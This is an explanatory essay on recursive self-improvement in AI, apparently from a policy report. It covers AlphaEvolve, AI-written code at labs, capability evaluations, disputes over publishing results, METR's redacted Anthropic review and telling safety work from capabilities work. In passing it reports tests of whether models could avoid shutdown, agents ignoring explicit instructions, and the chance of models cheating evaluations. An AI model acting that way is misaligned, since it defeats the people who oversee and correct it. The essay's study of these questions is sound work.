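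Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with better language models. Improving Gemini therefore improves AlphaEvolve, which makes the next Gemini cheaper to train. This loop is real but very weak on the reported figures. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the field gains 1 per cent in about three days. The engineers' time saved may be worth more than the computing power saved, but Google has not quantified its effect on later models.

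A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its AI chips. In two days, the agent found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of data that a computer needs to reach quickly), work that had previously taken people months. The announcement doesn't update the figure for Gemini's training time, so it provides little evidence about whether the loop has become stronger. All of these results come from Google itself.

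People still have to decide what to improve and how to score it, and AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that require someone to do an experiment by hand. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts working for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts could be accurate if a first attempt is quick to set up but a useful one takes many revisions.

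Savings in computing also don't automatically go to AI research. Better scheduling frees capacity for everything that runs in Google's data centers, and an engineer might work on it only to reduce the electricity bill. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, expected just over half of Google's investment in machine-learning computing that year to go to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. The amount a saving strengthens the loop therefore depends on the company's budget as well as the algorithm.

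### Programmers' tools become tools for building models

Building a model involves a lot of programming. A company that develops a coding assistant for programmers in general will probably use it on its own code, including the code that trains and tests the next model. If that model is better at programming, the next assistant, which is built on it, will be better too.

Early assistants mostly offered code completion, where a programmer types the beginning of a piece of code and the model suggests the rest. Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand from 2021 to 2023, then began copying short passages from chatbots. From 2025 they used agents that could edit whole files and, later, run code. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Anthropic released a preview of its agent Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent.

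Google's figures show a similar rise. AI generated 25 per cent of its new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a figure of around 30 per cent for 2025, which suggests most of the increase came after the first few months of that year.

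The two companies count different things. Anthropic counts lines merged into its production software that it can trace to Claude. It considers this count conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not traced to Claude include files that other programs generated automatically. Its leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier version of that claim. That version came about seven months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months.

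Google counts new code that AI generates and engineers approve. Its programmers also work on maps, email and many other products, so the figure doesn't mean AI writes 75 per cent of the code for training Gemini. Both companies report on themselves and sell coding tools, and outsiders can't repeat the count. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls Google's claims of faster work "pretty impossible to fact-check".

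Anthropic provides more direct evidence that general coding skill carries over to building models. It describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. A web developer might use the same method to find out why a checkout page fails. Anthropic chose this example, so it illustrates the kind of work Claude can do but not how often it succeeds.

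Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training would speed up far less. The models' results can still be usefully compared because they all started from the same code.

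### Results show others what is possible

When an experiment succeeds, other researchers learn that the approach is worth their time, and some of them will apply it to AI. A benchmark can have the same effect by giving developers a target, as can a safety method that also makes models more useful.

OpenEvolve is an open-source program that follows AlphaEvolve's general design. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) uses it to write faster kernels for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses it for a problem in pure mathematics, fitting as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones while avoiding certain patterns. The mathematicians say that AlphaEvolve's successes helped persuade them to try this kind of search. That is unusually clear evidence of influence, although their result does little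 for AI development. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several other recent systems of this kind, including CodeEvolve and KernelFoundry.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, FunSearch, could evolve a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines. Some of the later projects might have started from FunSearch if AlphaEvolve had never appeared, so it is hard to say how much one result caused another.

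### The objection that everything counts

By this standard, almost all of computer science contributes to RSI. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found faster ways to sort lists, which programmers now use in real software, according to Scientific American. Some of that software presumably prepares training data. Better compilers, better memory chips and cheaper electricity also help. Knowing that her project "contributes to RSI" doesn't help a researcher decide what to do, because the same is probably true of whatever she would do instead.

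Counting only breakthroughs would not solve the problem, because it would miss most of the progress. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up. Anthropic similarly says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

Experiments differ in how relevant they are to self-improvement, though the objection is right that asking only whether an experiment contributes is useless for making decisions. Almost every device in a house uses electricity, but someone planning a power grid has good reason to think about electric cars and ignore doorbells.

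An experiment's gains can also shrink before they reach AI development as a whole. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, cited in Business Standard, argues that self-improvement is "lossy" because friction builds up as models become more complex and people still have to manage the complexity. In a small example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training.

Four factors help to judge how relevant an experiment is:

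- **Generality of the method.** A method that works on many tasks is more likely to be useful in AI research. AlphaEvolve has also reduced errors in a DNA-sequencing model by 30 per cent and improved a logistics company's delivery routes by 10.4 per cent, as Google DeepMind reports.
- **Closeness to AI development.** This is the number of further steps before the result affects the next model. Developers can use a new training method immediately, while a discovery about human vision might first need someone to turn it into an algorithm.
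- **Size of the gain.** AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving was worth about three days of progress, while halving the cost of training would be worth about seven and a half months.
- **Whether others would soon have found it.** If another group would have published the same method three months later, the experiment brought its benefits forward by only three months.

These factors roughly multiply rather than add, so even a huge gain contributes almost nothing to a self-improvement loop if nobody can use the method in AI research.

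### Applying the factors

The table applies the factors to three imaginary projects.

| | Medical image classifier | Faster training algorithm | Agent that runs AI experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Low; it recognizes one disease on one type of scan | High if it works for many networks and sizes | High for research that computers can carry out |
| Closeness | Several steps away | Ready for the next training run | Does part of the research itself |
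| Size of gain | Perhaps large for patients, but close to zero for AI research | Measurable in advance, at least on small models | Uncertain, and limited by computing power and judgment |
| Would others soon find it? | Makes little difference | Often, since many groups are looking | Probably, since several groups build such agents |
| Relevance to RSI | Negligible | Moderate to high | High if a leading laboratory uses it |

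The classifier's rating applies to a hospital team that trains an existing network on its own scans. If the team has very few scans and invents a network design that learns from less data, the design could be useful far beyond medicine. A project should be judged by what is new about it, since its intended use can be misleading. In the AlphaEvolve illustration, for instance, the agent matters to RSI, but the image classifier it improves hardly matters.

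Suppose the training algorithm cuts the computing power needed for a training run by 20 per cent. A laboratory can then do 25 per cent more training on the same chips, because 1/0.8 is 1.25. With efficiency tripling every year, that gain equals about two and a half months of progress. The estimate would be much lower if the method worked only on small models, which are often all a university can afford to test.

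The agent is harder to rate, because its value depends on how good its experiments are. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 per cent was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 per cent was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

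Other groups are building similar agents. Business Standard reports that The AI Scientist, from researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, generates research ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers about them. One more agent of about the same quality would therefore add little to the field. The effect also depends on how the agent is used. Students who use one to train tiny networks are unlikely to affect a frontier model.

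The question of whether others would soon have made the same discovery is the easiest of the four to abuse, because any laboratory can claim that a competitor would have made it anyway. If they all go ahead for that reason, the discovery comes sooner than if they had all held back. A single researcher may reasonably consider what happens if she alone stops, but a funder or government that can influence many groups should ask what happens if they all stop.

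The factors also depend on what people know at the time. In 2017 a careful reviewer could have seen that the transformer was general, because Vaswani and colleagues had tried it on parsing, and that it took much less computation to train than earlier models. But the reviewer would probably have rated it far from self-improvement, since the language models of the day could not do useful AI research. The design came closer only when later models learned to program, years after it was published.

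## Measuring and publishing capabilities without increasing them

To find out whether a model can do AI research, testers usually have to give it some AI research to do. Running a test doesn't change the model's weights, so in a narrow sense testers can observe a capability without creating it. But they may have to build better tools to see what the model can do, and the model's answers may be useful discoveries. Developers can also turn the test into training material, and published results may persuade other companies to invest more.

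### How a test of AI research ability works

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses "evaluation" for the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, the tasks and the grading. Tests of AI research that a computer can score generally have four parts:

- **A task** with a definite goal, such as making a training program faster without making the resulting model worse.
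- **A computing environment** where the model can edit files and run code, with a fixed allowance of time and chips.
- **An automatic score** from a program, or verifier, that runs the finished work and measures it.
- **A human baseline**, which is how well skilled people do on the same task.

METR's RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, under time limits (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours. The result depends on the time limit, because the models of the time led the experts for only about the first two hours. A two-hour test would have suggested that AI was already ahead.

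Later models quickly reached the top of many such tests. In CORE-Bench, a model reruns published studies from their code and data to confirm the results. Anthropic reports that scores rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. *wunan's shortform* quotes a complaint that one of Anthropic's system cards described scores on all of the company's AI research tests as close to the maximum. A test can no longer show which models are better at research once most of them score near the top.

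Newer tests use tasks closer to real AI development. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to post-train small language models. MLS-Bench has agents improve machine-learning methods and compares the improvements with expert work. Kirgis and colleagues also list a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline. If testers keep making the tasks more realistic, agents taking the tests will at some point be doing AI research.

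### From test to training environment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program adjusts its weights according to the scores. Suppose J(w) is the average score of a model with weights w. An evaluation estimates J(w) and stops there. Training goes on to change the weights:

w_new = w + α · ∇J(w)

Here ∇J(w) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average score fastest, and α sets the size of the step. In practice, the training program makes the choices made in high-scoring attempts more likely and those made in low-scoring attempts less likely.

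To train a model on a capability test, a developer needs a task, an environment and an automatic score. A human baseline is useful for judging progress, but training works without it. Anyone who publishes the task, environment and score has therefore published most of a training setup. A model trained on only seven problems would mostly learn those seven, but a developer could use them as examples for writing a thousand more.

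A test can also drive improvement while the model's weights stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its parent agents partly by their SWE-bench scores, so the benchmark became part of the selection process in a self-improvement experiment.

Testers may also have to make a system more capable before they can measure it. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes early tests of whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Her team wrote a small amount of code that let a language model run programs and act more like an agent. They also asked what the model could do after further training. Without this work, which researchers call elicitation, a test may miss abilities that a customer with better tools would soon find.

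How much elicitation adds to AI development depends on whether the testers' tools are better than the ones developers already have. Kirgis and colleagues tested with existing agent programs, OpenClaw and Codex, and made only changes that would help with machine-learning research in general. This kept the tools from fitting the test questions too closely, but it also meant that any improvements would have been the easiest kind to reuse. Their main fix, however, was to a bug in OpenClaw.

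### A test whose answers are efficiency gains

Anthropic's training-code task, in which Claude speeds up a program that trains a small AI model, is the clearest case in which the answers themselves could be useful. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the new version must still pass the same correctness checks. The score is

speed-up = original running time / new running time

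A program that took 52 minutes would take about 17 minutes with Claude Opus 4's average speed-up of about 3 times, and one minute with Claude Mythos Preview's average of about 52 times.

Every successful answer is a program that trains at least one small model faster. Whether the speedup is useful outside the test depends on what made the original program slow. Fixing a mistake that no production code contains helps nobody, but if Claude finds a faster way to do a calculation that large models also need, an engineer could copy it. AlphaEvolve's faster kernels were useful in this way because it started from programs that Google was using.

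Testers could reduce the risk by starting from a deliberately inefficient program whose faults experts already know how to fix. A model could then show skill without discovering anything new, but the strongest models would fix all the known faults, and the test could not measure their skill beyond that. Testers could instead record the running time and delete the code, but then nobody could later check whether the model had cheated or learn why it did well.

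Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, it rated the model's choice better only about 20 per cent of the time.

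The records from this test could make good training data, even though the test doesn't produce a faster program, because they pair difficult decisions with evidence of what happened afterwards. The records also come from confidential work, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

### Open-ended questions

Kirgis and colleagues built a test without an automatic score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for chips, and web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

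Both authors rejected the agents' papers, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with 1. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging chips, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgment. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. One reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

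Using this test for training would be difficult. Reinforcement learning normally needs far more attempts than this kind of test can supply, and a far cheaper way to score them. At the full budget, 1,000 attempts would cost $3 million in model use alone, and experts would need days to review each paper. An agent can also look up the answer once the original paper is public.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The agents in their study sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that human experts later criticized. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers are reliable. They also list the agents' failures, such as ignoring explicit instructions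 and leaving more than half of their model budget unspent, which gives developers some idea of what to fix.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the software probably wasn't the main cause. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable quantities, as Anthropic argues, a model could fail their test and still greatly speed up AI development.

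### The argument over sharing results

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, was deciding how much of its work to release. Paul Christiano, then head of the center, argued for publishing more about what AI systems can do, including tasks, results and descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. He also favored sharing small improvements in agent design when the results were hard to describe without them.

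He argued that companies take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. The people advancing AI already know their systems well, so public information mostly helps everyone else. As a "wild guess", he estimated that its benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

Part of his argument was that some acceleration pays itself back. If researchers make the easy improvements to agents today, fewer remain for later, when companies would have invested heavily and made them quickly. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would give back half a day later, and that a day later, with powerful systems to study, would be worth about twice as much. In units of present days, the net value is

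−1 + g · v

where g is the time given back and v is how much more a later day is worth. With g at 0.5 and v at 2, the result is zero, so the acceleration costs nothing overall. Christiano considered values of g from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, which give results from −1 to +0.8. The argument therefore depends heavily on a number nobody has measured. He also expected g to be lower in areas that already attract heavy investment. Agents are now such an area, so this part of his case is weaker than it was in 2023.

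His argument about who learns from publication has held up better. The surveyed collaborators' prediction about engineering was wrong, which suggests that even people who work on AI can misjudge current systems until someone tests them.

Opponents worry that a good result will reveal a profitable use for AI and attract investment, or help researchers compare designs and improve them faster. Christiano also thought that progress on language-model agents might be good for safety, because people can read the steps such agents take. Critics replied that companies would increasingly train agents on whole tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. One of these critics still favored sharing information about capabilities, so the case for publication doesn't depend on Christiano's claim.

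Nate Soares of MIRI thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they revealed dangerous abilities. If nobody acts on their warnings, evaluations don't justify even a small acceleration in capabilities. This is probably the most serious objection to Christiano's estimate, which assumes that better information will change what companies and governments do.

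In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether funding better measurements would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Cotra had chosen the people herself and was proposing to fund the work, and the replies were not anonymous. The survey shows support was common among people worried about AI risk, but it is weak evidence that they were right.

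### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Christiano was mainly discussing what agents can do. For its November 2026 report on the acceleration at Anthropic, METR also needed evidence about how the company improves its models. According to thezvi, METR saw measures of efficiency in different stages of training, computing power by type of training, and records crediting progress to particular staff.

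METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat, METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

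Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

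The roadmap argument is plausible for some of this evidence. If a chart showed that one type of training had produced half of the past year's gains, a competitor could move its budget there without paying for the experiments behind that finding. A chart of benchmark scores by date would be much less useful to it. The redactions were better at withholding the methods than the incentive to compete, because even the published conclusion gives competitors some encouragement by suggesting that heavy use of AI in research is worthwhile.

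It is hard to know how much the safety reason mattered, because both of McCandlish's reasons are grounds for removing the same material, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Giving the full report to a public body in confidence would largely address both concerns, provided nothing leaked.

Much of the missing evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. This ambiguity makes the loss more serious, because other economists or AI researchers might have interpreted the same data differently.

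Redactions don't always matter this much. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that these omissions didn't affect the conclusions. The evaluation measured what one model could do, which is easier to report without explaining how a company improves its models.

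### Four ways to limit what gets out

Testers and companies can hold back different parts of the evidence.

| Approach | What it protects | Cost in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Private test sets | Tasks and scoring programs that developers could train on | Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks are sound |
| Results without methods | Tools, training details and successful solutions | Nobody else can repeat the work |
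| Tests on older models | Abilities of the newest models | Results are out of date |
| Access for outside evaluators | Confidential evidence, which only the evaluators see | The public has to trust the evaluators |

**Private test sets.** Keeping tasks secret stops other developers from training on them and models from memorizing the answers, but the test's owner can still train on them. Benchmarks often contain ambiguous or unsolvable questions, as Anthropic notes, and fewer people can find these if the questions are secret. METR has relied on Anthropic's internal AI research tests when reviewing the company's risk reports, so readers of those reviews can't examine some of the main evidence. Using unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did, is a compromise. The questions were secret during the test, and the researchers could release much of the material afterwards.

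One approach is to publish results without methods, as the team that became METR did in 2023 when it described tests of GPT-4 and Claude but withheld transcripts and details of its agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more. A company that publishes only results can also choose which ones to mention, and where. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers multiple weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card. Competitors can learn from such a bare claim that the approach works, but safety researchers have little to check.

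**Tests on older models.** Researchers can develop and publish a test using a model that everyone already has. This avoids revealing anything about the newest systems, but it also leaves their capabilities unmeasured. Anthropic says that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the newest model could handle tasks about eight times as long as a model from a year earlier, after three doublings. In METR's study, the acceleration looked smaller in data from released models alone. Three of the models behind its findings had finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

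Outside evaluators working inside a company can see its current models and confidential methods without publishing them. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. This arrangement is separate from the November study and appears to set stricter limits on what Anthropic may remove. Only the most trusted evaluators get these terms, and those with the least access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

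Earlier in October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One proposed safeguard would protect trade secrets by stopping evaluators from working inside two companies at once, but it would also make the companies harder to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, who may have reason to avoid disputes if they want to keep their access.

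Outside reviewers with access to internal data can correct a company's public account even when most of the evidence stays secret. According to ETV Bharat, METR compared Anthropic's public August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

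## Separating safety research from capabilities research

Redactions and private tests limit what other people learn from AI research. Many proposals would instead restrict capabilities research itself and leave safety research free. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same with fewer resources, while safety research aims to make them behave as intended or to detect when they don't. Anthropic's proposed waiting period, for example, exempts safety research. To apply such an exemption, someone has to tell the two apart, and many projects are plausibly both. A training method that stops a model from making up facts makes it both safer to rely on and a better research assistant.

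### Aims, effects and the balance between them

The simplest criterion is the researcher's aim, which is easy to apply because researchers usually state their aims when they ask for money or computing time. But other people can use a result for something its discoverers never intended, as happened with the transformer. Aims are also easy to relabel. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways in which capabilities work can acquire a safety label. Even without deliberate deception, people may assume that a project is about safety because a safety team did it, a company may want to look responsible, or an applicant may want a grant from a funder that supports safety.

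Another criterion is whether the work makes AI systems more capable, regardless of its aims. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning or planning, that comes as a side effect of safety work. They consider the effect of these gains on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They recommend that safety researchers avoid such side effects where they can, and that they measure and report both how much a method improves the safety goal and whether people could use it to raise general capability.

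They also propose a weaker, relative criterion, which is whether a method improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have done. They give no formula for this, but one way to write it is

extra safety = ΔS − b · ΔC

A method's extra safety is ΔS − bΔC, where ΔS is the change in a safety score, ΔC is the change in a capability score, and b is how much the safety score usually rises with each point of capability. Suppose image classifiers usually gain 2 points at detecting unfamiliar images for every point of accuracy. A method that adds 3 points of accuracy and 6 points of detection then has an extra safety of zero, because that much accuracy usually brings 6 points of detection anyway. A method that adds 4 points of detection and no accuracy has an extra safety of 4.

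The two criteria based on effects can rank methods differently. With the same b, a method that adds 10 points of accuracy and 30 points of detection has an extra safety of 10. It beats the previous method on the relative criterion but adds far more capability. For a rule meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the effect on capability seems more relevant, because a model that is good at AI research can help build its successor whether or not it has become safer. Someone concerned with the overall risk from AI might reasonably prefer the relative criterion.

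Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the capabilities. This reply was more persuasive in 2022 than it is now for problems that appear only in the newest models, though someone else will usually have built those models.

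### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

To apply either criterion based on effects, researchers need safety scores that measure something other than capability. Ren and colleagues tested whether common benchmarks do. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most:

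capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of standardized benchmark scores, and PC₁ holds the weights. The resulting score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation between the two rankings can range from −100 per cent, when the order is reversed, to 100 per cent, when it is the same. They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

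| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Social bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Accurate confidence | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
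| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a company could raise its "safety" scores just by training a larger model. More capable models scored higher on older robustness tests, which alter the wording of a question, but were no better at the related task of resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

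The calibration results show that a measure's correlation with accuracy depends on its formula. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them are right. The Brier score, a popular measure, combines the calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model's answers become more accurate. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent. RMS calibration error leaves that term out, and its correlation was only 20.1 per cent.

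These correlations compare different models, so they don't show that a particular method is capabilities research. A researcher who improves the Brier score of one fixed model without changing its accuracy has improved its calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this but point out that once a benchmark becomes popular, people often ignore the condition that accuracy stay unchanged. A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities, though a high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will probably improve it anyway. A strongly negative correlation doesn't mean the property is independent of capabilities, because making a model worse at everything can improve its WMDP score. The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, many of them small, so the correlations may be different for today's models.

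### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety method that turned out to be commercially valuable. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

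P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, for instance, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher scores. This method is attractive for safety because nobody has to write down exactly what good behavior is. But people also prefer correct and useful answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a model that learns to satisfy preferences about summaries or code may simply become more capable.

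Paul Christiano has defended the work he did on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible ways to align an AI system, or make it pursue the goals people intend, involve humans evaluating what it does. Researchers therefore had to get this working before they could study where it fails. He also argues that the work's commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. If safety researchers had avoided it, companies might have picked up the improvement later and all at once. He doesn't claim that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

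Critics point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in November 2022. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was responsible for most of its success. Christiano replied that $10 billion would be only 2 to 5 per cent of a year's investment, and that without ChatGPT's release advanced AI would have arrived perhaps one to four weeks later. He also thought that a convenient, free chat interface explained much of the excitement. Comparing OpenAI's models from before and after it adopted RLHF doesn't settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, because the company may have changed the training data at the same time.

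Another objection is that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety work achieved nothing either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. This is right, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit. Christiano's work was safety research by the criterion of aim, but probably not by the criterion of capability, since RLHF made models more useful for a wide range of tasks. Whether it meets the relative criterion is disputed, because people disagree about how much safety RLHF provides in systems that human judges can no longer follow.

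### Interpretability and whether to publish it

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network's weights produce its behavior. It could let developers check whether a model is deceiving them without relying on its answers. It might also help engineers build better networks. The usual example is "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic studied them to understand how models learn from a prompt. The designers of H3, a type of network meant to handle long texts with less computation than attention requires, later cited this research as an inspiration.

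People disagree about how much such examples matter. Skeptics in online discussions of H3 and its successors noted that researchers had studied networks on small artificial tasks long before, so interpretability deserved only a little of the credit. One also argued that none of the claimed gains had lasted in larger models. By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that close study of attention has led to fundamental improvements in models, though it counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability. It recommends looking for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, which are the methods most likely to fail a capability-based test for safety research.

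*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports the field but argues that publishing its findings involves a real tradeoff. It recommends sharing findings that could significantly advance the most capable systems only within a network of researchers from different organizations who promise not to use them that way. Supporters of publication reply that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so safety gains more from open results. Software for looking inside models also improves mainly because many people use and fix it. One supporter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for good tools that everyone could use.

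Much of this disagreement is about how successful interpretability will become. One critic of publication thought current work was harmless mostly because it explained so little. If researchers could understand a network's method well enough to rewrite it as an ordinary program, they would know much more about how to control and improve the network. A rule that exempted "interpretability" by name could therefore apply to harmless studies at first and later extend to important capabilities research.

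Anthropic does not treat any research area as automatically safe to publish. It says it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

### Automated alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators reported two experiments in which AI agents did safety research. If agents can do this well, safety research may keep up with rapid progress in capabilities. But the same agents may also be able to do capabilities research.

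#### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the technical details of Anthropic's April 2026 test, in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than they are. A small language model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

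PGR = (result − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

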